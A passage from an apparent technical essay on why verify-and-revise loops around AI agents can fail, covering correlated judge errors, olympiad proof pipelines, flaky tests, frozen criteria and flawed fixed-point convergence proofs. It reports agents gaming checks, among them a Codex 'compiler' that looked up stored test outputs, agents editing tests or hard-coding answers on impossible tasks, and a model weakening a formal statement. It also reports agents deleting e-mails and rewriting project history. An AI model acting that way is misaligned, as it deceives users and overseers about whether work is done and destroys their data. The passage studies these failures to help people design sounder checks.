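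| Checks required | Incorrect work that passes | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 25% |
| Five, independent errors | 0.24% | 96% |
| Five, some answers more plausible than others | 12% | 36% |
| Five, same verdict every time | 30% | 25% |

Measuring *f* with a single check cannot distinguish the last three rows. The user has to check the same incorrect answers repeatedly and see whether the acceptances are spread across them or concentrated on a few.

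Iyengar analysed published verdicts from eight model judges on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of the 11,015 incorrect answers. If the judges' errors were independent, five random judges in a row would all accept 3.3% of the incorrect answers. But at least six of the eight judges agreed in accepting a third of them. Each of those answers would pass five random judges at least 24% of the time, so the true figure is about 8% or more.

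A majority vote among checker calls can raise the false acceptance rate, since it makes the more likely verdict on an answer even more likely. If each call has a 75% chance of accepting a particular incorrect answer, a majority of nine independent calls accepts it 95% of the time. In Iyengar's measurements on MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for incorrect answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%.

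The extra calls lower the share of accepted answers that are correct if they raise the acceptance rate of incorrect answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. Here the rate rose by 5.2% of its previous value for incorrect answers and by 2.6% for correct ones, so the share would fall on a task with these rates. The rates vary between tasks, and the extra calls lowered the share on 61% of them, but the average across tasks hardly changed.

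The same nine calls helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They reduced acceptance of incorrect answers by a quarter and slightly increased acceptance of correct ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. The number of judges doesn't predict which of these results a user will get, so finding out requires a labelled sample from the user's own task.

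### The olympiad pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop around repeated checks by a model. Their pipeline writes proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to justify every step.
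2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it, which gives it a second allowance of reasoning.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, checks each step and reports critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the argument is incomplete.
4. An optional review removes mistaken findings from the report.
5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.

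The loop ends after five passes or ten failures in a row. The review in step 4 is meant to reduce false rejections, and the five passes are meant to reduce false acceptances.

Huang and Yang argue that if the checker misses an error once, it may still find it the next time. That is true of random misses, but because the same model writes and checks the proof, it may accept the same faulty argument every time. They report that their checker seldom missed critical errors, but this is an impression from long use, and they acknowledge having no quantitative results on its reliability.

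The pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When each model instead chose the best of its own 32 solutions to each problem, it scored between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline repeatedly until it found a solution, and their paper doesn't give the number of runs. In an independent test by the evaluation project MathArena on a 2025 competition for university students, the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

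*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which also presents a competing Google system, reports a less favourable result. The researchers ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of 30 proof problems, and human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. The pipeline raised the model's score from 55.2% to 69.5% of the points on the basic set, and from 17.6% to 24.8% on the advanced set.

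Even so, the pipeline earned only 24.8% of the points on the advanced set, or 52 out of 210, which is enough for at most seven proofs with full marks. It therefore failed to produce a complete and correct proof on at least 23 of the 30 problems. The scores don't show how often it gave up on these problems and how often it accepted a faulty proof.

The formula for fresh retries implies that a smaller share of accepted work is correct when correct work is rarer. This is a reason to be cautious about the proofs the pipeline accepts on hard problems. Measuring that share would require expert grades for the accepted proofs alone.

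### Checks that omit part of the requirement

A perfectly consistent checker can still accept incorrect work if it leaves part of the requirement untested. The month-first parser with the fallback passes the three date-parsing tests every time the loop runs them, because no test contains an ambiguous date such as 03/04/2025.

For these tests, *f* is the share of the model's incorrect functions that have the fallback or some other flaw the tests don't cover. If every incorrect function simply read the month first, *f* would be zero. After a revision, *f* may be much higher, because the feedback concerns only the Christmas Day test, and adding the fallback is an easy way to pass it. The formulas above treat *f* as constant, so they can be too optimistic about a loop that revises work against a fixed set of tests.

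One remedy is to test random dates, which turns the omission into a random error. The parser misreads 132 of the 365 dates in a non-leap year, so one random date has a 36% chance of exposing the fallback. Ten random dates expose it 98.9% of the time, and drawing new dates each round makes the rounds' results independent. This helps only with inputs the test can generate. A test that draws only properly formatted dates will never reveal that the function also accepts malformed strings such as 3/4/2025.

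### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents' visible test results overstate the quality of their software. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which it can run any number of times. The researchers then run hidden tests on the software the agent wrote.

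The visible tests cover features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For example, one visible test for a database might join two tables and another might group the rows of a single table. A hidden test could then do both in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements, because the specification already covers the combinations. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

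The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap tended to be larger for weaker models and longer programs. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

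In the most extreme example, the task was to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table. Its 2,900-line "compiler" looked up each test program in that table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent selected versions by their visible score, so it chose the lookup table instead. A loop that keeps the version with the best test results can therefore discard better work.

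Such deliberate shortcuts were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. The researchers count the whole gap as "reward hacking", a term for earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. But the hidden tests are also harder, so an agent that honestly tries to meet the specification could fail them. Whatever the cause, a user can't rely on the visible tests alone to show that the work meets the specification.

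More rounds did not reliably close the gap, and with several agents and search methods it grew later in the run. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help when the agent can do the work but had no reason to. They also warn that the hidden tests are a finite sample, so a small gap does not prove that a program is correct.

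When a model passes tests by cheating, its abilities also become harder to measure. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR scores cheating.

Suppose that, in 100 runs on eight-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly in 40, passes by cheating in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, 40% if the evaluator counts it as failure and 50% if the evaluator excludes those runs. The model's estimated time horizon could therefore be above, below or exactly eight hours depending on how the evaluator treats cheating, with no change in the model's behaviour.

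### What an acceptance establishes

Tests, model judges and proof checkers support different conclusions when they accept a piece of work.

| Checker | What an acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong | Effect of repeating the same check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | The work gave the expected results on those inputs | Behaviour on other inputs, or the expected results themselves | None, unless the work or environment behaves randomly |
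| Model judge | The judge found no disqualifying fault on that occasion | Any part of the work, including faults that the judge tends to miss | Removes random errors but not shared ones |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The match between the formal statement and the requirement | None |

Model judges are the most flexible of the three, but their reliability varies greatly with what they judge. Luong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare final answers with known ones. It accepted 1 of 275 incorrect answers and rejected 8 of 525 correct ones. Models were much less reliable at judging whole proofs without a reference solution. On 1,000 proofs that human experts had sorted into four grades of roughly equal size, the best of five models chose the right grade 54% of the time, where random guessing would score about 25%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones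 may do better.

A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules of logic to every step of a proof. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as free of false acceptances, which is accurate with respect to the formal statement. Most papers in their survey that use one are about mathematics, where researchers often start from statements others have already formalized. A user who wants to prove that a program meets a written requirement has to translate the requirement into a formal statement first.

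For the date parser, someone might formalize the requirement as "for every string that names a real date in the form DD/MM/YYYY, the function returns a real date in the form YYYY-MM-DD". The parser with the fallback satisfies this statement, because the fourth of March is a real date. A valid proof of the statement would therefore pass the proof checker, and the loop would return the faulty parser.

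A better statement would require that for a valid date, the output has the same day, month and year as the input, and that any other string raises an error. Even then, the formal definition of a valid date could be wrong. If it treated every fourth year as a leap year, the statement would require the function to accept 29/02/1900, a date that never existed. The checker would then accept only functions that violate the written requirement. If the definition contradicted itself so that no string counted as a valid date, the part of the statement about valid dates would hold for any function.

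More rounds can't correct a faulty formal statement, and neither can a second proof checker that receives the same one. The risk is greater if the model writes both the statement and the program, because it can then make the proof easier by weakening the statement. The model may write the statement in the first stage of the four-stage pipeline that Dantas and colleagues analysed. Someone who knows the requirement has to read the statement before the loop starts and keep the agent from changing it. This is usually much less work than reviewing the program and its proof. The reader can also test the statement on known examples, such as a correct parser it should allow and the fallback parser it should rule out.

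## What the environment must be like

To converge, a loop needs a capable model, an accurate checker, and an environment that meets four conditions. The environment consists of the agent's files, tools, tests, reviewers and outside services. When a condition isn't met, there are usually signs in the run log, which records every command, edit and verdict.

| Condition | Signs of a breach in the run log | How to confirm it |
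|---|---|---|
| The agent can meet the requirement with the tools it has | The same check fails in every round and every fresh run, or passes only after an edit to the tests | Run a known correct solution through the checker |
| The requirement stays the same | New objections concern parts that the agent didn't change, or the tests or library versions differ from those in round one | Check an early version again and compare the verdicts |
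| The agent can recover from its mistakes | A command deletes or overwrites something, and every later round fails for the same reason | Restore the starting files and see whether that failure goes away |
| The same work gets the same result when the checker runs again | The verdict changes although no file has changed | Check one version several times |

A long series of failures can also just mean that the task is hard, so the signs need confirming.

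### Requirements that no attempt can meet

If the Christmas Day test has the typo described earlier, no function can both meet the written requirement and pass the tests. Extra rounds only give the agent more chances to cheat. *SpecGuard* (2026) calls such tasks conflicted and cites an experiment, ImpossibleBench, in which researchers deliberately corrupted the tests. Agents commonly edited the tests or hard-coded the expected outputs instead of reporting the conflict. The loop can therefore accept a result for an impossible task. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that impossible tasks are useful for research because any reported success on them must be a shortcut.

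Repeated failure does not prove that a task is impossible. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 82 engineering tasks. Each task comes with a script that meets all the criteria in a single pass. There were up to three tasks that no agent solved, but the scripts show that those were possible too. The researchers also confirmed that the checker rejects the starting files, so no task was already complete at the start.

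Users often run an agent because they don't have a correct solution to test. They can still check that the agent has the permissions and network access it needs, and that the criteria don't contradict one another. *SpecGuard* has a model write a formal specification from the task description, without seeing the tests. The proof checker Lean then certifies a conflict if the specification and the tests cannot both hold. If the model mistranslates the description, this could produce a conflict that the original task doesn't have.

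### Mistakes that ruin the task

Suppose the agent must also use its parser to convert a file of customers' dates. It tries the month-first version on the only copy, and the script saves a blank wherever the parser raises an error. Every date after the 12th of the month is gone. A later round may fix the parser, but the agent can no longer complete the task. The guarantee based on a minimum chance of success fails because the chance of success is zero in every later round.

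Let *s* be the chance that a round succeeds and *u* the chance that it ruins the task. Otherwise the agent is back where it started. If *W* is the chance of ever succeeding, then:

```
W = s + (1 − s − u)W,   so   W = s / (s + u)
```

With *s* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.01, 91% of runs eventually succeed. If *s* falls to 0.01, only half do, even though the risk of a fatal mistake in each round is unchanged. Runs then last 50 rounds on average instead of 9, which gives the agent more time to make such a mistake. Allowing more rounds cannot raise either success rate.

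For 99% of runs to succeed, *u* can be at most *s*/99. At *s* = 0.1, that is about one ruinous round in 1,000, or about one ruinous call in 30,000 if each round contains 30 tool calls.

Nobody seems to have published a value of *u* for coding agents. The nearest evidence is in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which examined 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. About 90% of these episodes led only to wasted effort and lost trust, and 8.4% caused damage that was usually local and reversible. Eleven episodes (0.07%) were more severe, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. These percentages are shares of episodes, not of rounds. Developers were also present to intervene, so an unattended loop could do worse.

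An agent can make ruinous mistakes without an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, and 62 of them involved no attacker. In one, an assistant was told only to suggest e-mails for deletion. It lost that instruction when it condensed its context, then deleted more than 200 e-mails.

### What resets and checkpoints restore

A reset returns the files to their starting state. If each start has a 50% chance of success, as in the harder example above, seven starts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. But the loop has to detect that the task is ruined, and a reset discards good work along with the damage.

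In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six.

- An agent that carried on from there created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals.
- An agent that started again after each failure got the originals back, but also lost its finished library repairs. None of its 26 restarts met every criterion.
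- An agent that could return to a checkpoint went back to the moment before it ran the program. It kept the repairs and a note about the setting, and completed the task.

The third agent used AgentRewind, which saves the files and the agent's context together at each step. The researchers also tried both carrying on and rewinding on each of 50 stuck runs. Carrying on rescued 8% of the runs and rewinding rescued 30%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of tasks, the agent solved 83% by rewinding, 79% by carrying on and 71% by restarting. The experiments set no limit on tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

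The files must be restored along with the agent's context. Without file restoration, GPT-5.4's success rate on the 82 tasks fell from 88% to 44%, below the 62% it achieved by simply carrying on. The agent's context probably no longer matched the files it was working on.

| Method | What it restores | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Files as they were in a saved version, called a commit | Changes nobody had committed, untracked files, outside databases |
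| Workspace checkpoint | Every file in the agent's folder | Effects of network requests, outside services and running programs |
| Clean reset | The starting files and an empty context | Good work done since the start, and any outside effects |
| Compensating action, such as a refund | A state that the user accepts as equivalent | Whatever people learned or did in the meantime |

An undo can destroy other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. In Git, a command meant to remove the agent's commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The tests used small artificial files, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

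According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, someone has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Once an agent has published a password or sent an e-mail, no backup can satisfy the third requirement.

Rewinding can also lead an agent to repeat an outside action. If an agent makes a payment and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, it may have no record of the payment and make it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis that demonstrated such double payments. One defence is to record outside actions in a log that a rewind doesn't erase, and to check the log before each new action. For actions that can't be undone, requiring a person's approval first is safer.

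### Mistakes that agents leave in place

An agent may not undo its mistakes even when it could. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave coding agents 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks each. The agents did each task after the first twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier changes.

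In 68% of the later tasks, the agent's own code already failed tests from earlier tasks. Only 1.9% of those tasks ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7% when agents started the same tasks from the developers' code. The 1.9% does not measure how likely agents are to repair old faults, because they never saw these tests and were not told to fix old failures. The old faults also made new work succeed 7.6 percentage points less often. Starting from the agent's earlier code was no measurable disadvantage when that code passed all its tests.

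A loop should run every earlier test after each change and feed the failures back to the agent, because otherwise faults can build up over a long project while each new task appears to go well.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the specifications grew. None completed any of the 36 problems, and the best agent passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. The agents faced a changing requirement on top of the difficulty of building on their earlier mistakes.

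### Requirements that change during the run

The changes in *SlopCodeBench* are deliberate, but a loop's requirement can also change unintentionally. This happens when the loop stops only once a model reviewer has no more objections, because each review may impose a different requirement.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had Claude models review unchanged code for security faults five times. Snyk, which ran the study, used its own scanner's findings as the reference. Of the findings that matched the reference, 85% appeared in all five reviews. Of the 161 others, half appeared in only one review. How often this happened varied greatly between models, and one version of Claude Opus produced no one-off findings.

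Some of the extra findings were probably real faults that Snyk's product had missed. But a reviewer can also be consistent and wrong. All 25 reviews of one program reported the same database vulnerability in a function that never contacts a database. In a larger example of inconsistency, *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports 243 different findings from ten identical scans. Only 56 appeared in every scan, and 55 appeared in just one.

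A reviewer who objects late may have found a real fault that they missed earlier, or may have added a demand that was never in the requirement, which changes the target. Both kinds of objection look the same in the log, so someone has to compare each one with the written requirement.

Suppose the work is already correct, but a reviewer raises one mistaken objection per round on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent events). The reviewer raises none in 37% of rounds, so approval takes 2.7 rounds on average. If three such reviewers must all approve in the same round, the chance of approval in any round falls to 5% and the average wait rises to 20 rounds.

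The same calculation applies to the log in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where models audited a set of prompts. Over nine rounds, they found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 new issues. The final zero is encouraging but not conclusive, because a reviewer that still found one issue per round on average would report zero more than a third of the time.

Reviewers may also lose track of earlier rounds. In tests of multi-round code review, *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that models reported faults as new after the developer had fixed them, and stopped mentioning others that were still there.

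Reviewers can make demands that no single version satisfies, such as when one says the date parser must raise an error for a malformed string and another says it must return an empty value. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a single run in which reviewers proposed incompatible fixes for the same fault and the loop ran out of rounds. Research on code review suggests that much of the disagreement may be random. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), different models shared 36 correct findings, while five runs of the same model shared only 27.

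The agent can also change the target by editing the tests or writing new ones. *RepoClean* (2026) describes an agent that had to remove obsolete code but deleted an interface the program still needed. The agent then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone, and the test passed.

Software from outside the project can also change. If the checker installs the latest version of a date library each round, a new release can break a function that the agent hasn't touched.

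### Freezing the criteria

A user can restore a fixed target by setting the criteria before the loop starts and keeping them where the agent cannot edit them. This means fixing the written requirement, the tests, the reviewer's model and instructions, and the version of every library. The same work then counts as correct in round ten as in round one, so the success, repair and damage probabilities keep the same meaning throughout. If the criteria change during the loop, correct work can become incorrect without any revision, so Correct is no longer an absorbing state.

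*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) measured what happens when models may freely revise a grading checklist. One checklist initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Claude Opus repeatedly revised it, it passed only 5.6% in one trial and 11.1% in another, mainly because the model had added a requirement to give advice on fixing the problems. Revision can also loosen the criteria. When the same model started from a different checklist, it removed a general check for completeness, and the share of certain faults that the checklist caught fell from 100% to 25% or less.

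If the criteria are wrong, freezing them keeps the mistake in place. With the three original date tests frozen, the loop would accept the parser with the fallback. People often notice what the criteria leave out only after looking at real attempts. *DoGBench* (2026) does this while writing its criteria, by comparing several candidate answers and judging whether each difference between them matters to the reader.

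It is therefore better to test the criteria on a few trial attempts before freezing them. If a mistake is found during the run, the user should stop, correct the criteria and recheck all the saved versions, since one that failed before may now pass. Labels from someone who knows the right answers are essential here. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* also reports an attempt to repair a faulty checklist using model-written tests. The checklist gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of the 72 tests in every round, yet it still passed only 5.6% of correct reports.

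### Checks that give different results

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. A common response is to run it again until it passes. Suppose an incorrect function has a 5% chance of passing each time. The chance that it passes at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% after five runs, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

If correct functions pass 95% of the time, passing a single run multiplies the odds that a function is correct by 19, as in the last section. Passing at least once in up to ten runs multiplies those odds by only 2.5.

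A better rule is to fix the number of runs in advance and count all the results. With the rates above and independent runs, requiring at least two passes in three runs accepts 99.3% of correct functions and 0.7% of incorrect ones. For some tests, though, one failure is enough to reject the work. If the fallback parser misreads one randomly drawn date, it is wrong, however many other runs it passes. The loop should save that date and include it in every later check.

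Flaky results are common among the failures that developers choose to investigate. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied automated builds, which compile and test software, in 1,960 Java projects. Of the 52,610 builds that developers had rerun, excluding those that had only been waiting for approval, 68% changed outcome with no change to the code, some only after 20 reruns. The main causes were flaky tests, network trouble and problems fetching libraries. Developers tend to rerun builds they already distrust, so the 68% doesn't apply to builds in general. Flaky builds made up about 0.7% of all builds, which is a minimum because developers never reran most of the others.

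The share of failures that are false alarms matters more for an agent, because each false alarm can prompt an unnecessary revision. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) found that 25% of job failures at the telecommunications company TELUS were flaky.

Rerunning a test doesn't always reveal that it is flaky. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026), 61 of 137 tests known to be flaky passed every time when run up to 100 times on different hardware. A test suite that looks stable on the user's computer may be flaky on the machine where the agent works.

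Model judges range from fairly stable to very unstable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers twice at temperature zero. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. A loop depends on the verdict for one piece of work, so a judge can have a steady average and still be too unstable to control it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each case eight times on whether the agent had admitted to leaving a review incomplete, and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. That question is narrower than asking which of two answers is better, which may partly explain the difference.

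## Why an output that stops changing need not be correct

Even if each draft differs less from the one before, the loop may not be approaching a correct answer. Some papers try to prove that it is by using Stefan Banach's 1922 fixed-point theorem. When its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that a process settles, but not that the result meets a requirement. Nobody has shown that those conditions hold for a language model's revisions.

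### The fixed-point theorem

A map *T* turns each point *x* into a point *T*(*x*), and a fixed point is one that the map leaves unchanged. *T* is a contraction if there is a number *c* below 1 such that, for every pair of points *x* and *y*:

```
distance(T(x), T(y)) ≤ c × distance(x, y)
```

According to Banach's theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads there from any start. After *n* steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most *c*ⁿ times what it was at first. (The space must also be complete, which means that it has no gaps where a limit should be.)

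For example, *T*(*x*) = *x*/2 + 3 halves the distance between any two numbers, and its fixed point is 6. Repeating it from 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and from 10 gives 8, 7, 6.5, with both sequences approaching 6. If the requirement were that the number equal 10, this loop would converge to the wrong number from every start, including 10.

Unless *c* is known, a small last step does not show that the process is nearly finished. A lemma in *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows* (2026) implies that the remaining distance is at most *c*/(1 − *c*) times the last step. At *c* = 0.5, the remaining distance is no more than the last step, but at *c* = 0.99 it could be 99 times as large.

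A map can have a fixed point without repeated application converging to it. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) contrasts Banach's theorem with Brouwer's, which guarantees only that a fixed point exists. Repeatedly turning a disc by 90 degrees leaves its centre in place, but every other point keeps circling. A process can also settle without being a contraction. *On Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Fixed Point Convergence* (2026) notes that Banach's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, repeatedly applying *x*/(1 + *x*) to 1 gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on towards 0, although no single contraction constant *c* below 1 works for all positive numbers. A loop may therefore settle even if its revision step is not a contraction.

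### What a proof about revisions would need

To apply the theorem to a revision step, someone would have to define a distance between texts and show that revising any two texts multiplies the distance between them by at most some fixed factor below 1. They would also have to show that the same draft always leads to the same revision, and that the fixed point meets the requirement.

Under edit distance, a revision step can be a contraction only if it ignores its input. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so it is always a whole number. A contraction would have to turn two drafts one character apart into revisions less than one character apart, which means identical revisions. Since a series of single-character changes connects any two texts, every draft would have to lead to the same revision.

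Researchers usually compare the texts' embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The distances between these can be fractions. But two outputs can be close in text or meaning even when only one is correct. For example, two date parsers may differ only in their date format, `%d/%m/%Y` in one and `%m/%d/%Y` in the other, and only the first is correct if the requirement is to read dates with the day first.

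Requiring the same shrinking factor for every pair of outputs is an even stronger condition. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, asked models to rephrase a sentence repeatedly, always choosing the most likely token. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Because each step swaps these two sentences, the distance between them stays the same under any distance measure, so the step cannot be a contraction. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar cycles in 15 rounds of paraphrasing with several open and commercial models.

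For most tasks, a good revision step should not be a contraction, because a contraction has only one fixed point. There are many correct ways to write a date parser, for example, and each is a fixed point if the revision step leaves correct work alone.

For the loop to have a fixed point, the same draft must also always produce the same revision, which most services don't guarantee even at temperature zero. If the loop keeps its history, the model's input is the whole context, not just the latest draft, and that context has no fixed point because it grows every round.

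The theorem does apply to some neural networks. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes one that repeatedly updates a list of numbers. The proof uses a limit λ on how much the network can stretch distances and a factor α that scales the list before each update. If αλ is below 1, the update is a contraction. Someone who can only send prompts to a model and read the replies knows neither λ nor α.

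Even a complete proof of contraction would not show that the final output is correct. A step that always returned the month-first parser would reduce the distance between any two drafts to zero and settle after one round. For settling to imply correctness, the step would have to change every incorrect draft. A loop with a perfect checker could do this by always changing rejected drafts and leaving accepted ones alone. The guarantee would then come from the checker and would not require a contraction.

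### When the revision step is random

When the model samples at random, each draft leads to a probability distribution over possible revisions. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) analyses repeated rewriting with a standard measure, the Dobrushin coefficient. This is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of revisions produced from any two drafts. If it is below 1, each round reduces the distance between any two distributions of drafts by at least that factor. The loop then approaches a single long-run distribution from any start, although the text may keep changing forever.

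That distribution can put most of its probability on incorrect work. In the two-state chain of correct and incorrect work, each revision multiplies the distance from the limit *r*/(*r* + *d*) by 1 − *r* − *d*, and the coefficient is the absolute value of that factor. With *r* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.18, the coefficient is 0.8 and the limit is 10% correct. After 20 revisions, 11.0% of runs are correct if all of them started correct and 9.9% if all started incorrect, so the starting point makes little difference and about nine runs in ten are wrong.

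A loop whose output soon stops depending on its starting point isn't necessarily accurate either. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, had Qwen3-4B solve problems from two mathematics competitions and then solve each one ten more times. When every prompt included the model's previous solution, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 63.6%. In a second version, the prompt included a solution to an unrelated problem instead, and accuracy fell to 50.6%. The model couldn't see its previous solution in this version, so each round was in effect a fresh attempt, and the coefficient for any one problem was about zero, the fastest contraction possible. The first version contracted more slowly but gave better answers because it kept useful work from earlier rounds.

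In theory, a model that gives every text some probability has a coefficient below 1, because any two drafts share some possible revisions. But the coefficient may be so close to 1 that no realistic number of rounds makes a difference. If the software samples from a shortened list of tokens, two drafts may share no possible revisions, which would make the coefficient for one round exactly 1.

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves contraction for models that edit tokens in place, but only by assuming that each token depends weakly on the others. Tokens in a program can depend strongly on each other. For example, swapping the day and month in one line can make another line wrong.

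Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences for 500 rounds each, using random sampling. Depending on where the sentences came from, 66% to 76% of the runs still produced sentences between rounds 451 and 500 that had not appeared earlier in the run. They then estimated a long-run distribution from the first half of each run. This estimate predicted the second half slightly worse than the first half's frequencies did, so the runs had not settled into a stable long-run distribution either.

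### Drafts that change less on average

Shrivastava withdrew the contraction theorem partly because nobody has proved that language-model generation has a contraction factor below 1, and partly because repeated calls to a model can give different results. The replacement proof shows only that the loop halts.

The remaining part of the original idea was a conjecture that the distance between successive drafts doesn't increase on average. Shrivastava tested it on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several passages. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B wrote answers and another criticised them. Each question had six drafts, which gave five distances between successive drafts, or 300 across all questions. The distance was one minus the cosine of the angle between two drafts' embeddings, so it was 0 if they pointed the same way and 1 if they were at right angles.

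The mean distance was 0.040, and 80% of the distances were below 0.06, the loop's threshold for treating a draft as unchanged. Distances fell by about 0.009 per round on average, a statistically significant trend, but they fell in every round for only about 5% of the questions. Under a contraction, they would fall in every round for every question until the text stopped changing. Five distances in random order would fall steadily in 1 case out of 120, so 5% is more than would be expected by chance but far less than the theorem requires.

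Even a steady fall in the size of the changes between drafts would not be enough to show that the drafts converge. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so a process that takes them all in the same direction never settles. Small cosine distances can also add up to more than their sum. Five steps of 0.02 in the same direction take a draft 0.46 from where it began, rather than 0.10, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle.

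One question asks whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the reference answer is no. The distances between consecutive drafts, for the first four drafts, were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, while the answer grew from 16 words to 162. The last step had a distance of only 0.007, yet it lengthened the answer from 110 words to 162. The distances don't measure whether any of the drafts were correct. Across all 60 questions, the drafts settled without any measured gain in quality.

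### A contraction proof for contract revision

*RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove with Banach's theorem that repeatedly rewriting a legal contract converges to a single fixed point, which is the kind of claim that Shrivastava withdrew. In its system, one agent lists the risks in the contract, a second rewrites the contract to remove them, and a third checks the result and sends back instructions.

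The proof treats each version of the contract as a point *x* in a continuous space and the risk as a function *R*(*x*). Each rewrite is supposed to be a step of gradient descent, a method that moves downhill on the function. The gradient ∇*R* gives the direction and steepness of the slope, and η is the step size, so the new point is *x* − η∇*R*(*x*). The proof starts with this inequality:

```
distance(T(x), T(y)) ≤ distance(x, y) + η × distance(∇R(x), ∇R(y))
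```

The proof assumes that *R* is smooth, which means that the gradient changes between any two points by at most *L* times the distance between them. Substituting this into the inequality gives a factor of 1 + η*L*, which is above 1, so the inequality allows the two points to move apart. Xu and colleagues then assume that *R* is also strongly convex near its minimum, with η below 2/*L*, and state without further argument that the factor is below 1.

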